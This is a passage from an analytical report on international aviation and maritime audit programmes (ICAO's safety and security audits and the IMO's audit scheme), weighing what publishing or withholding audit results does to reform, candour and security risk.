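| Results in 2014 | 159 | 62.47% | Eight audit areas |
| Results at the end of 2024 | 159 | 68.67% | Eight audit areas |

The largest rise, about 15 points, came before ICAO published any state's results. That figure is somewhat too high, because the follow-up average leaves out the states that never sent a plan, and their systems were among the weakest. But Blumenkron also reports the average for the same 152 states at both visits, and it rose from 70.7 to 86.7 per cent. States therefore made substantial improvements without publication, when only other governments could read even a summary of the audit. Publication may have prompted further improvements.

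Scores dropped in the second cycle because the audits had a wider scope. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, reports a later rise from 2014 to 2024. For 2025, ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* gives an average of 69 per cent, and the trade site Aviación al Día gives 69.8. ICAO generally published scores for audited states throughout this period, so there is no group of states with unpublished scores for comparison.

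Among states that ICAO audited more than once between 2014 and 2024, 50 results rose, by an average of 20.76 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15.34. ICAO takes the balance as a sign that its programme works. But more than two in five results got worse, so for many regulators the prospect of a low public score was not enough to keep them up to standard.

The averages also have technical weaknesses. ICAO recalculates every state's score when it amends the audit questions, so part of any change in an average may come from the amended questions. It also updates few scores each year. ICAO has 193 member states and carried out 20 audits and other activities in 2025, according to the programme's newsletter, *Insight* (2026), so the average for that year mixes new results with old ones. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took charge of the programme in 2026, told the newsletter that ICAO needed to explore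 time limits for old results, although it had made no formal decision.

A better test would use the fact that states consented to publication at different times between 2006 and 2008. It would check whether states that released their results early corrected more deficiencies before the deadline than states that held out until then. Even then, the early group might have consented because it was already improving. Neither Blumenkron nor ICAO's report makes this comparison.

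### Better laws, weaker enforcement

Goldstein and Sapra warn that publicity may lead bank managers to prepare for the test, and ICAO's figures partly support this warning. Between 2014 and 2024, scores for the five elements that a state sets up, such as laws, staff qualifications and manuals, rose by an average of 9.6 points. Scores for the three elements that cover how the state uses its system rose by about 3.7, and the score for resolving safety issues rose by only 2.0. ICAO also found that states often wrote their technical guidance on air navigation to mirror the audit questions, which often left inspectors who used it unsure what to check and how.

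One would expect this pattern whether or not governments were working to raise a published score, because even without such an effort a ministry can write a manual much faster than it can build an inspectorate that will ground an airline. Comparing the same two groups of elements before and after 2006 would help, but the change in the scope of the audits complicates that comparison.

Corrective action plans should offer more direct evidence of reform, but ICAO's totals do not give a completion rate. ICAO reported that its auditors identified 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985. Many of the closed findings may date from earlier audits, so dividing one number by the other would not show how much of their plans states had completed. The closest figure to a completion rate is from 2004, when the 36 lagging states made up about 24 per cent of those ICAO had revisited. Even urgent warnings do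 not always lead to quick repairs. In a paper for its 2025 Assembly, ICAO reported eight unresolved significant safety concerns from 2022 to 2024 and another open since 2018.

There is better evidence that governments care about the score. ICAO's public web page, *Safety Audit Results*, lets anyone compare states, and newspapers use such figures to rank countries. Oman Observer's *Oman ranked 5th globally for implementing air safety measures* celebrated the country's rise from 133rd place in 2020, with 60.47 per cent, to fifth, with 95.95 per cent. Izuora (2026), in *Nigeria Records Improved Aviation Safety Performance*, reported that Nigeria's score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent after an ICAO visit in April 2026.

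Nigeria's score rose as a result of a validation mission, in which a team checks whether the state has fixed faults that an earlier audit found. The rise is therefore evidence that Nigeria fixed known faults, but not that anyone searched for new ones. Cases like this do not show whether the state would have made the same repairs if only other governments could have seen its score.

Accident rates are a poorer guide to the effects of publication. Blumenkron reports that scheduled flights had 1.3 fatal accidents per million departures in 1994 to 1999 and 0.8 in 2000 to 2004. This is a fall of about 38 per cent, not just over 60 per cent as she states, and it came before ICAO released audit results to the public. In Africa the rate rose from 3.6 in the late 1990s to 5.0 in 2000 to 2004.

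She also cites later figures from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, which show fewer losses of Western-built jets in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East between 2005 and 2007. But the rate for a single region can vary widely from year to year. In Russia and its neighbours, it went from zero to 8.60 per million flights and back to zero in the same three years. ICAO itself credits the long decline in fatal accidents to several causes, including better technology.

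### Help that arrived at the same time

Many states that failed to improve in the first cycle lacked money and staff. In its report to the 2004 Assembly, as quoted by Blumenkron, ICAO attributed most of the poor progress to "resource-related problems" and very few cases to a lack of political will. Publicity may persuade an unwilling minister who has the means to act, but it does not give a state the trained airworthiness inspectors it lacks.

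States received more help with resources over the same years that audit results became more public. ICAO's technical cooperation bureau ran about 120 projects a year on an average annual budget of US$55 million. Groups of neighbouring states pooled inspectors and shared the cost of writing regulations. In 2007 the Council adopted a regional plan for Africa, with an estimated US$3.8 million for its first phase, and ICAO set up a branch to help states carry out their corrective action plans. A state that improved after 2006 may have had a public chart, a visiting expert and a new training budget at the same time.

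ICAO's regional figures suggest that something besides publicity made a difference. Between 2014 and 2024, the average score for qualified technical staff rose from 34.5 to 61.0 per cent in western and central Africa, and from 31.3 to 59.8 per cent in eastern and southern Africa. The score for resolving safety issues, meanwhile, fell in both of ICAO's American regions. ICAO published results for all these states, so publication cannot explain the difference between them. African states also started lower, so they had more room to improve, and these figures alone do not show how much any one programme contributed.

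The effects of aid and publicity are hard to separate, even in principle, because publicity helped to attract aid. Blumenkron notes that IATA and other donors wanted to see audit results before they paid for assistance, and publication let them do so. If a state published its chart, attracted a donor and then hired inspectors, publication contributed to the hiring. But it would have done so by attracting aid rather than through the shame that people usually have in mind, and it would not work where no donor came forward.

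### The American and European lists

Some governments judged foreign regulators long before ICAO published its results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began its International Aviation Safety Assessments in 1992, after a Colombian airliner crashed on Long Island in 1990 and killed 73 people. FAA teams visit another country's regulator, compare its laws, staff and licensing with ICAO's standards, and place the country in Category 1 if it complies or Category 2 if it does not. In 1994 the US Department of Transportation made the findings public and encouraged passengers to choose American airlines over those of deficient states. By June 2008 twenty states were in Category 2.

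The European Union lists airlines instead of states. European inspectors had been checking foreign aircraft on the ground since 1996, and a regulation of December 2005 created a common list of banned carriers, with each case decided on its merits. By July 2008 the list covered 156 airlines from 13 states. Both programmes collect their own evidence, and Blumenkron says ICAO's reports are not a core element of either, although they carry weight as an official source.

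The lists complicate any claim about the effect of ICAO's publicity, because they put pressure on some of the same governments. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Swaziland all left the table of unaudited and unrevisited states between 2006 and 2008, and all five had airlines on the European list in July 2008. They may have welcomed ICAO's auditors in the hope of getting a ban lifted, which would matter much more to an airline than a chart on a website.

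Blumenkron thinks that both lists damaged the listed countries' airlines and tourist trade, and that they encouraged compliance. But she gives no measurements of lost passengers or revenue, and does not compare how quickly listed and unlisted states reformed. She reports that between 2004 and 2008 Argentina, Ecuador, Greece and Venezuela moved up to Category 1, while Ghana and Ukraine moved down.

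Her main objection is that a government can present commercial protection as a safety measure. She takes an example from Paul Dempsey, an air law professor at McGill. The FAA downgraded Venezuela in 1995 and did not reassess it for years, although ICAO twice found improvements. Meanwhile, American airlines came to dominate the routes between the two countries. In January 2006 Venezuela threatened to halt their flights, and the FAA then reassessed the country and passed it. Dempsey also mentions a rumour that Ecuador won its upgrade by threatening American oil contracts, but he concedes that nobody had published this claim.

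Blumenkron also compares the categories with ICAO's own results. After ICAO's follow-up visits, Paraguay had everything the auditors had asked for and Uruguay lacked 8.23 per cent of it, yet both were in Category 2 in 2008. Venezuela and Portugal lacked more, 11.73 and 16.93 per cent, but neither was in Category 2. She suspects that politics explains the difference.

The comparison is suggestive at best. ICAO's figures dated from 2001 to 2004, while the FAA's ratings were current in 2008, and a regulator could have deteriorated in between. ICAO's figures also covered only three subjects and recorded progress on known faults. Blumenkron treats Ecuador as a weaker state that got a better rating than Uruguay, but in her own table Ecuador lacked only 5.26 per cent after its follow-up visit.

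Another objection is that an airline facing a ban in Europe may fly its newest aircraft there and its older ones to countries that keep no list of banned airlines. This moves the danger to passengers whose governments inspect less.

The reply to the charge of misuse is that a ban may benefit a competitor and still be justified, because the Chicago Convention lets a government refuse substandard certificates. Blumenkron suggests testing a government's good faith by whether it also stops its own airlines from flying to the country whose oversight it distrusts. This test is reasonable if the fault lies in that country's airports or air traffic control, which every airline uses, but it makes less sense if the fault lies in how the country supervises its own airlines, since a visiting airline answers chiefly to its own regulator.

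Secrecy would not have prevented misuse either. The FAA began rating states seven years before USOAP existed, and a government without ICAO's results can still act on its own inspections or on rumour. Public results at least give a state something to cite in its defence, and they let outsiders notice a rating that looks odd, as Blumenkron did. She also proposed that ICAO audit how governments use one another's results. Such audits would address misuse without withholding results, though ICAO would have to judge the motives of some of its most powerful members.

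### Evidence on candour

The most direct test of officials' candour would compare what a state reports about itself before a visit with what the auditors then find. ICAO has both sets of information, because states complete compliance checklists in advance. A wider gap between the two after 2006 would suggest that the prospect of publication had made officials less frank. Neither ICAO's report for 2022 to 2024 nor Blumenkron makes this comparison.

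Scores cannot replace that test, because a regulator's score would rise whether it fixed a fault or successfully hid it. In 2026, ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to assess how states supervise companies' safety management systems. Part of the course covered how to distinguish a process that exists only on paper from one that people actually use.

From 2022 to 2024, states postponed ten visits or other audit activities, which ICAO called a significant increase, and ICAO completed almost a hundred. In 2025, states postponed seven and ICAO completed 20. A government with a good but old score has a reason to delay a new audit, because the score stays on the public website until a new one replaces it. It may equally be short of staff or want time to finish correcting problems. ICAO gives the reasons for postponements in its activity plan, which only member states can read.

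ICAO has responded by putting more pressure on states. It asks them to give at least 120 days' notice of a postponement and, except in exceptional circumstances, to reimburse any costs it cannot recover if they give less. If a state keeps postponing, ICAO can send a mandatory information request and may eventually declare a significant safety concern. Such a declaration would help prevent states from benefiting from evasion, but it would also extend a warning about immediate danger to cover a lack of cooperation.

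However, some states were already evading ICAO before publication began. In the first cycle, when full reports were confidential, seven states ignored ICAO's repeated requests for a corrective action plan, and others would not answer when it proposed dates for a follow-up visit. Because confidentiality had removed the threat of public embarrassment, fear of publicity was not the main obstacle for these governments.

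There is more evidence about the auditors' own candour, in the reports that states chose to publish. AeroSafety World read the first 14 reports of the second cycle and found plain criticism of rich countries as well as poor ones. Belgium, Canada, Italy and New Zealand, for example, had a policy of telling ICAO where their rules departed from its standards but no systematic way of finding those departures. The auditors were therefore still willing to criticise states when their reports might be published. But the public versions were abridged, and states had volunteered them, so the harshest passages may have stayed in the confidential reports. Officials with access to both versions could check this.

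The auditors also depend on the governments they examine. ICAO does not have enough staff to meet the demand for audits, so it borrows experts from member states. At the end of 2024, its roster held 114 auditors. ICAO also asks audited states for feedback, and those that replied in 2022 to 2024 were 94 per cent satisfied, which could reflect either fair or lenient auditing.

One recorded change in openness is that some governments let the public read less of their second audit than of their first. According to AeroSafety World's lists, nineteen states that had released a full summary report from the first cycle had, by July 2008, released or agreed to release only the one-page chart from the second. Denmark, Greece and Sweden were among them.

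## ICAO's aviation security audits, where detailed findings stay restricted

ICAO's Universal Security Audit Programme (USAP) audits how well states protect aviation against deliberate attack. The public cannot read any country's results. The safety and security audit programmes cover the same member states and use similar methods, so USAP gives a rough idea of what happens when ICAO shows audit results only to governments.

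### What the security auditors examine

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, evaluations had already found that states worldwide fell well short of ICAO's security standards. The attacks made the problem urgent, and ICAO responded by creating the Universal Security Audit Programme (USAP), partly to restore public confidence in flying, according to ICAO's *Background and Evolution*. The ICAO Assembly mandated the programme in Resolution A33-1, and audits began in 2002. By the end of 2007, auditors had covered 181 member states, according to ICAO's *The First Cycle of USAP Audits and Follow-up Visits*. United Nations security restrictions kept them out of nine others.

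The auditors measured each state against Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, which covers the screening of passengers, baggage and cargo, access to restricted parts of airports, and the response to an attack. They now also check the security-related standards in Annex 9, which deals with border formalities.

After the first cycle, ICAO shifted the emphasis of its audits from compliance to oversight. Under Resolution A36-20 of September 2007, it focused where possible on whether a state could supervise its own aviation security. It audited 177 member states in this second cycle, according to ICAO's *The Second Cycle of USAP Audits*. Resolution A38-15 of 2013 led ICAO to replace fixed cycles with continuous monitoring, which started in 2015 and prioritizes states where the risk is greater.

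ICAO gives a state four to six months' notice of an audit and sends it a questionnaire and a request for documents. When auditors come in person, they visit the national authority and at least one airport, according to ICAO's *The Audit Process*. ICAO sends the state a confidential report within 60 days, and the state then has 60 days to submit a corrective action plan. Because of the airport visits, a security report can describe a weakness at a particular place, which a report on a safety authority's laws and staffing seldom does.

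### Who receives the results

Anyone can buy the programme's manual, ICAO's *Security Audit Reference (Doc 9807)* (2021), for US$96 and read how the audits work, but the results are not open to the public. ICAO's *USAP Principles* and its report to the 2025 Assembly show the following levels of release.

| Document | Audited state | Other member states | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit report | Yes | No | No |
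| Two summary charts | Yes | Yes, on a secure website | No |
| Unresolved significant security concern | Yes, with the detailed finding | Only the fact that it exists | Only worldwide totals |
| World averages and common weaknesses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At first, other governments received no security audit results about a named state. In September 2007, while many states were still deciding whether to publish their safety results, ICAO's Assembly told the Council to consider a "limited level of transparency" for security audits. The Council took the first step in February 2010 by approving a procedure for urgent concerns. For audits under continuous monitoring, it later approved a new memorandum with states that lets ICAO show every member two charts. One shows how far the audited state has implemented the critical elements of security oversight, and the other shows how far it complies with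 Annex 17. Governments can also see some information from the second cycle of audits, according to ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*.

The 2025 Assembly kept this arrangement. ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 13* (2025) recommends a text that endorses "a limited level of disclosure" for the same reason as in 2007, that governments need to know about unresolved concerns but sensitive information must stay out of public view. The policy statement appears as Resolution A42-18 in ICAO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Assembly* (2025). Since 2007, ICAO has given governments somewhat more access to the results but has not opened them to the public.

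The procedure for urgent concerns is the most restrictive part by comparison with safety. ICAO declares a significant security concern when a national authority lets aviation activities continue although a critical control, such as passenger screening or cargo security, falls below the minimum and creates an immediate risk. It works as follows:

1. The auditors tell the state about a preliminary concern during the visit.
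2. If an ICAO committee confirms the concern, the state receives the detailed finding within 15 days of the closing briefing.
3. The state has up to 15 more days to fix or reduce the problem.
4. If it fails, ICAO tells all member states that an unresolved concern exists, but not what it is.

A foreign government may therefore wait a month and then learn only that the country has a critical security problem, not what or where it is. If the problem were a safety concern, the government would receive the technical details.

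A government can still ask the audited state directly, or request extra protection for flights into its territory. Some governments also have agreements to accept each other's security measures so that, for example, they need not screen transfer passengers twice. ICAO's policy is that such agreements should be based on continuous checks and a regular exchange of information. Governments with these agreements probably learn much more than the charts show, while a government without one may have little other information.

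ICAO (2025) followed the same division in its report to the 2025 Assembly, naming the six countries with unresolved safety concerns (Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe) but not the 11 with unresolved security concerns. It also listed every country that had received a mission to validate safety fixes, but gave only the yearly number of security validation missions. Those missions check whether a country has dealt with an urgent concern, so naming the countries visited would have revealed which ones had such a concern.

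### The attacker as a reader

ICAO justifies confidentiality by the "special sensitivity" of aviation security information. The concern is what a hostile reader could do with the report, so this justification would hold even if officials were as frank in public as in private. Publishing a gap in passenger screening may make it more dangerous, because someone who wants to get a weapon on board can look for the airport that has it, whereas a cracked wing or a badly trained pilot is no more dangerous after publication.

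Publication can also shorten the time a weakness lasts, so the danger has to be set against the speed of repair. Suppose that publication makes a weakness *k* times as likely to cause harm on any given day. Let *T*<sub>s</sub> be the time the repair takes if the finding stays secret, and *T*<sub>p</sub> the time if it is public. Publication then reduces the total risk only if

*k* < *T*<sub>s</sub> / *T*<sub>p</sub>.

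For most safety findings, *k* is 1, so any gain in speed favours publication. For security findings, *k* can vary widely, as two invented examples illustrate.

Suppose an audit finds that a national authority has no qualified security inspectors. An attacker could not learn from this finding which airport to choose or how to get past its guards, and airport staff may be screening well without supervision. Suppose also that publication raises the daily risk by a fifth (*k* = 1.2), but that embarrassment gets inspectors hired in 18 months instead of three years. The ratio of repair times is 2, which is greater than *k*, so publication reduces the total risk.

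In the other, an audit finds that one screening step at a named airport does not work. An attacker who read this finding would know where to go and what to exploit. Suppose that *k* is 50 and that publicity cuts the repair time from ten days to five. The ratio is again 2, but publication now makes the total risk 25 times as great. Publication would do more harm than good even if it cut the repair time to a single day.

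ICAO's rule treats both findings alike because it withholds the whole report. But the published safety reports described shortages of inspectors in named countries, and ICAO itself tells the public, without naming the states, that 39 per cent of those audited have a significant shortage of qualified security inspectors with adequate legal powers. The argument that publication would help attackers is strong for the faulty screening step but much weaker for the missing inspectors. It would support dividing the report into a public part and a restricted part better than it supports withholding all of it.

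Two good replies support ICAO's position. A small country may have only one international airport, so a finding about the country is also a finding about that airport. Findings that are harmless separately may also be useful to an attacker when combined. A reader who knows that a state has no inspectors, does not certify its screeners and holds no exercises could reasonably guess that its checkpoints are weak. ICAO reports that about 48 per cent of audited states have not made sure that all their screeners are certified, and that 53 per cent do not hold regular exercises to test their contingency plans, so some states presumably have both faults.

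Many security faults lie in cargo sheds, staff entrances and equipment settings, where travellers can't see them. Critics of secrecy can point out that an attacker may discover a more visible fault, such as a lax checkpoint, by walking through it, while ordinary passengers remain ignorant. But such reconnaissance takes time and risks arrest, whereas a public table would let an attacker compare every audited country from home.

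A document that officials in every member state can open is hard to keep secret, which is a reason to withhold the details of an urgent concern from most members. That reason applies less to a government whose airlines fly to the affected airport every day. If that government knew which step was failing, it could have its airlines search passengers again at the gate. Under ICAO's procedure, however, it has to get this information from the state that has just missed its deadline.

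The argument is also much weaker once the state has fixed the fault. A report about a checkpoint fault that the airport fixed five years ago is little help to an attacker, unless the fault has returned. However, ICAO's principles set no date for releasing old reports.

### Results under restricted release

ICAO's report to the 2025 Assembly covers both programmes for the same three years, 2022 to 2024, which allows a limited comparison.

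| | Safety audits | Security audits |
|---|---|---|
| States audited since the programme began | 187 | 188 |
| Average score for oversight, end of 2024 | 67.71% | 72.01% |
| Three lowest elements | Resolving safety issues (57.14%), surveillance (63.07%), qualified staff (63.21%) | Quality control (55.60%), resolving security concerns (62.41%), approval and certification (64.62%) |
| Urgent concerns identified, 2022–2024 | 11 | 10 |
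| Urgent concerns resolved, 2022–2024 | 5 | 4 |
| Urgent concerns unresolved, end of 2024 | 9, in six states | 24, in 11 states |
| Of these, identified before 2022 | 1 | At least 14 |
| Activities postponed at states' request | 10 | 34 |

The safety average here covers all audited states, whereas the 68.67 per cent given earlier covered 159. The two programmes' audits use different questions, so the higher average for security does not show that restricted release works better. Annex 17 compliance stood at 70.65 per cent at the end of 2024, but this figure cannot be used to show a trend because ICAO changed the method of calculation during the period and says that this rules out a comparison.

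The three weakest elements in security are more informative. They all concern how a state uses its system rather than its laws and manuals. The lowest, "quality control", covers the state's own inspections and tests of its airports. The safety scores show a similar weakness, but security has no public score that a government could raise by fixing its paperwork first. The pattern can therefore arise without publicity, although governments may still care about a chart that other governments can see.

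States requested postponement of about 30 per cent of security audits, so withholding results from the public has not made governments eager to receive auditors. Some of the delays may have been justified, for example by conflict or a lack of staff. The committee's 2025 text includes a clause urging states to accept audits as scheduled unless *force majeure* prevents it.

The figures for urgent concerns are less favourable to secrecy. ICAO identified only ten security concerns in the three years, so at least 14 of the 24 still open at the end of 2024 must have been at least three years old. By ICAO's definition, each had created an immediate risk. Only one of the nine open safety concerns was that old. Publicity may have led countries to fix safety concerns faster, but other explanations are possible. ICAO carried out only seven security validation missions in the period, and some of the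 11 countries may have been too dangerous to visit, though outsiders cannot check this because the countries' names are secret.

States dealt with another 17 preliminary security concerns before ICAO told other governments about them. If the ten that ICAO counted as identified were those that missed the deadline, states dealt with 17 out of 27 in time. Like the release date in the earlier illustration, the deadline seems to suit problems that can be fixed quickly. A state may be able to post more guards or close a cargo entrance within two weeks, though this may reduce the risk only temporarily. Once the deadline has passed and ICAO has told other governments, it has less left to threaten the state with.

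In the longer term, ICAO also wants 65 per cent of states to score at least 75 per cent for security oversight by 2027, and 80 per cent to do so by 2030. At the end of 2024, 87 states, or 45 per cent of members, had reached that score. Another 39 would have to reach it to meet the 2027 target. ICAO carried out 84 security audits from 2022 to 2024. At that pace, nearly half of the audits through 2027 would have to show a state newly reaching 75 per cent, and no state could fall back below it.

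The report to the Assembly omits the most direct measure of reform, which is the share of corrective action plans that states have carried out. The committee's text calls those plans an "integral and crucial part" of the monitoring process. A worldwide completion rate would not identify any country or airport, so the risk of helping attackers is no reason to withhold it.

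## The IMO's confidential audits of maritime administrations, 2006 to 2025

The IMO let each audited state decide who could read its results, whereas ICAO made that decision for all its members' security audits. The IMO asked states to decide before the auditors arrived. By September 2019, every state audited under the compulsory scheme had agreed to let other governments read a summary of its results, but only three had agreed to make the summary public.

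### What a maritime administration does

A maritime administration keeps its country's register of ships. That country, as the flag state, must make sure its ships are sound, properly equipped and competently crewed wherever they sail. The administration's officials survey ships, issue certificates, check seafarers' qualifications, investigate accidents and penalize owners who break the rules. Many states delegate much of the survey work to "recognized organizations", usually private classification societies, and must supervise them. The administration or a sister agency also inspects foreign ships in the country's ports, maintains lights and buoys, and organizes search and rescue off the coast.

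Registering ships is also a business. Transparency International (2018), the anti-corruption organization, reported that about 75 per cent of ships were in open registries, which accept owners of any nationality, up from 13 per cent in 1958. Five of these registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands and Panama) held 52 per cent of the world's fleet. States with open registries typically compete for registration fees by offering low taxes, light regulation and financial secrecy, and an owner can move a ship to another register at will.

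Lenient rules attract shipowners to a flag state's register, but a reputation for bad ships drives the better owners away, because foreign port inspectors stop that register's ships more often. The state therefore benefits from looking strict, whether or not it is. Rival registers could also show a bad audit report to the state's customers. An aviation authority has less to fear from this, since an airline can't easily move to another country's register. Commercial competition makes shipping officials more likely to resist publication, but it also means that a negligent state could lose business if its audit were published.

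### From volunteers to compulsory audits

The IMO's Assembly approved a voluntary audit scheme in Resolution A.946(23). In 2005, it adopted the scheme's framework and procedures in Resolution A.974(24). The first audits followed in 2006.

The schedule for the later, compulsory audits shows roughly how many states had volunteered. The IMO listed states that had never completed a voluntary audit first, in random order, followed by the volunteers in the order auditors had visited them. In the version the IMO (2019) gave its Assembly, the volunteers appear to start at number 113, with Denmark, Cyprus and the United Kingdom, and run to number 173. According to notes in the schedule, eight more completed a voluntary audit and moved to the back of the list. On this reading, 69 of the 177 entries on the list, or about 39 per cent, were volunteers.

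All five of the big open registries are listed among the volunteers. They had a lot to lose from a damaging report, so confidentiality may well have mattered to them. It also let them advertise to shipowners that they had invited the IMO's auditors in, without having to show what the auditors had found.

On 4 December 2013 the Assembly adopted Resolution A.1067(28), which replaced the 2005 rules and prepared for compulsory audits. The resolution required an audit of each state at least every seven years. States also amended eight treaties, including the main conventions on safety at sea and pollution from ships, to require their parties to accept auditors. Most of the amendments took effect on 1 January 2016, and the first compulsory audit followed in February.

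Scheduling the volunteers' compulsory audits last rewarded them for having gone first, but it also meant that the compulsory scheme began with states that had little of the world's fleet. When the IMO updated the schedule for its 2021 Assembly, it had postponed most of the audits planned for 2020 because of the pandemic and had not yet audited any of the five big open registries under the compulsory scheme. The Marshall Islands expected auditors in June 2022, Liberia in January 2023, Panama in October 2023, and the Bahamas and Malta in 2024. More than half of the world's fleet was therefore registered in states whose last IMO audit took place when audits were still voluntary.

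The IMO (2023) announced in March 2023 that it had audited one hundred member states. It has since completed the first cycle of audits, which covered 168 states, or 94 per cent of its members by the IMO's count.

### Who could read what

In Resolution A.1067(28), the IMO (2013) specified which documents an audit produces and who may see them. Only the audited state, the audit team and the IMO's Secretary-General could read any report that named the state, unless the state authorized wider release.

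| Document | What it contains | Readers without further consent |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | Findings and observations, on which the state bases its repairs | Audited state, audit team, Secretary-General |
| Final report | The findings, the causes the state gives for them, its plan, its progress and unresolved issues | The same |
| Executive summary | A short account of the findings, in wording the state has accepted | The same |
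| Corrective action plan | What the state will repair and by when | The same |
| Comments on progress | The state's own account of its repairs, which the IMO does not check | The same |
| Consolidated summary | Findings, causes and repairs from several audits, with no state named | All member states |

Before the audit, a state signed a memorandum with the Secretary-General in which it gave or withheld consent to release, either to other member states or to the public. It could also authorize release of the final report later by official letter, or put any report on its own website.

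The resolution was ambiguous about how strongly states were obliged to authorize release. It listed authorizing release among the state's responsibilities, but also said that only the audited state had the right to authorize it. The auditor's manual that the IMO (2013) issued the next day said that states "should" give their authorization, but states that refused faced no consequences.

Auditors had much stricter obligations. Each signed a confidentiality statement that continued to bind them even if the state published its report. They had to hand back their documents and delete electronic copies from their computers before leaving the country. They could grant local reporters or trade unions an interview only with the state's consent and an official in the room, and could explain only their mandate and objectives.

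Release to member states was also limited. Under Circular Letter No. 3587 of September 2015, each government could name one person to read other states' released reports in an IMO database. Four years later, some governments had still not named anyone, and the IMO asked its Assembly to remind them. A maritime authority without a designated reader could hardly have been using the reports to choose which ships to inspect. ICAO, by comparison, had been giving its members full safety reports since the decision of 2004.

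### How many states agreed to release

By 13 September 2019 the IMO had carried out 69 compulsory audits. All the audited states had authorized it to give other member states the executive summary, the corrective action plan and the audited state's comments on progress. Three had authorized release to the public, but the IMO did not name them. Its count excludes anything that states put on their own websites.

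Some of these documents were not yet ready. Member states could read 67 executive summaries, 49 corrective action plans and 25 sets of comments on progress. The IMO had completed the final reports for 50 audits but had posted only two. It said the releases showed the "transparency and commitment" of the audited states. That is fair for the summaries, but it overstates the group's openness, because almost no state offered its full report even to other governments.

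Release of audit results to the public did not become general, contrary to Prescott's prediction about voluntary disclosure. One reason is that the states, unlike the banks Prescott described, decided whether to release their results before they knew them. A government that signs a memorandum before the audit can show only that it is confident of the results or doesn't mind their release.

But timing cannot be the whole explanation, because a state with a good final report could still have released it afterwards, and only two had done so through the IMO. It seems more likely that staying silent had no consequences and that most maritime administrations did what the others did. The IMO published no list of states that refused and set no deadline, whereas ICAO had done both when it asked its members for consent.

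Universal release to other governments is harder to interpret. States may have trusted one another with the results, or may simply have expected few people to read them.

### Speaking to the auditors

Keeping an audit report confidential does not protect a junior official from a superior. The IMO's manual recognized this problem and told auditors to interview people one at a time unless they had agreed otherwise in advance. It also said that supervisors should not interpret for their own staff. But Resolution A.1067(28) provided for an official from the audited area to accompany each auditor as a guide, and the manual allowed the guide to sit in on interviews. A surveyor who wanted to say that the office signed certificates without visiting the ships might therefore have had to say it in front of a colleague, even if the report stayed confidential.

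The IMO gave auditors conflicting instructions about candour. The resolution told them to state findings clearly and avoid "generalities and vague expressions", but it also told them and the state to make every effort to avoid disagreement over the findings. A state that still disagreed could have its objections attached to the report. The audit team leader wrote the executive summary, but the IMO could release it to other governments only after the audited state had accepted it.

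Governments also supplied the auditors. The IMO listed 237 qualified auditors in 2019, and a state had to agree to the leader and members of the team that would audit it. The rules required auditors to act independently of their own governments, but an official who audits another country one year may expect that country's officials to audit theirs the next. This could encourage leniency even in a report that few people will read.

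### What the first 18 audits found

The consolidated summaries offer the best view of the results. The IMO issued six of them between 2017 and 2023, covering 82 audits.

| Issued | Audits covered | When the audits took place |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 18 | 2016 |
| October 2018 | 15 | 2016 and 2017 |
| September 2019 | 17 | 2017 and 2018 |
| September 2020 | 18 | 2018 and 2019 |
| October 2021 | 7 | 2019 and 2020 |
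| October 2023 | 7 | 2021 and 2022 |

The IMO's secretariat examined the first summary in *Analysis of Consolidated Audit Summary Reports* (III 5/INF.3, 2018). Auditors had recorded 267 findings in the 18 states, an average of almost 15 each, and 21 observations, which concern non-mandatory parts of the audit standard. Of the total, 43 per cent concerned duties as a flag state, 31 per cent general matters such as legislation and record-keeping, 14 per cent ports and 12 per cent coasts.

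The faults that auditors found in the largest number of states were these:

| Area | States, out of 18 | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to the IMO | 18 | The state had not sent its laws or the reports that treaties require |
| National legislation | 17 | The state was late in turning treaty amendments into law |
| Applying the rules to its own ships | 17 | Staff lacked guidance and instructions |
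| Strategy (observations) | 16 | The state had no overall plan, or did not check whether it worked |
| Delegated surveys | 14 | The state did not supervise recognized organizations properly |
| Accident investigation | 13 | Investigations were not clearly independent and impartial |

Legislation lags because the IMO's main treaties use tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. A state that does nothing can therefore become bound by a rule that its own law does not contain, and its inspectors may have no power to enforce it. The secretariat counted 23 instances in which states had not enacted the necessary laws, 20 in which they had no legal basis for enforcement, and 40 in which enforcement measures were missing. It also noted in many findings that penalties were too light to deter anyone.

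These totals do not show how dangerous the faults were. A state gets a finding whether it forgets to send the IMO a copy of a decree or never checks the private surveyors who certify its ships. The IMO could often have discovered the most common failure, poor reporting, from its own files without sending a team.

The 18 states were also not typical members, because the scheduling rules put states that had not completed a voluntary audit first. The secretariat noted that they made up about 10 per cent of the membership, but they came from the part that had not taken part in voluntary audits for ten years. Their results probably make the average administration look worse than it was, and cannot show whether confidential audits had helped the states that volunteered.

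### The causes that states gave

After an audit, the state has to explain why each fault arose. The 18 states gave 748 root causes for the 288 findings and observations, about 2.6 each. The most common included missing laws and policies, a lack of written procedures, and shortages of money and staff. Several were embarrassing, such as not knowing about or not understanding a requirement.

The causes differed by treaty. For SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, management problems and missing policies or procedures made up about 61 per cent of 371 causes. Legislation was a more common cause for MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, where it accounted for a third of 217 causes, the same share as policies and procedures. The IMO can use this breakdown to decide whether to send a legal draftsman or a management adviser.

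Confidentiality may have made officials more frank, since a ministry would be reluctant to admit publicly that it had not understood a treaty it had signed. But states may also have had another reason to be frank, because most of these causes describe a lack of capacity, and a state that admits to that can ask the IMO for technical help. None of the causes that the secretariat singled out as most frequent concerns the commercial side of shipping, such as a registry's reluctance to penalize an owner who might take ships elsewhere. The states may not have had that problem, or may not have wanted to write it down even in a confidential document.

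ICAO's experience also suggests that some of these disclosures did not require secrecy. Its published safety reports identified countries with too few inspectors or with fines too low to deter anyone, and the IMO reported these faults, among others, without naming the countries. But the ICAO reports gave the auditors' conclusions, not the officials' explanations. Officials may well have explained more to the IMO because they expected fewer people to read it.

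### Repairs that nobody could count

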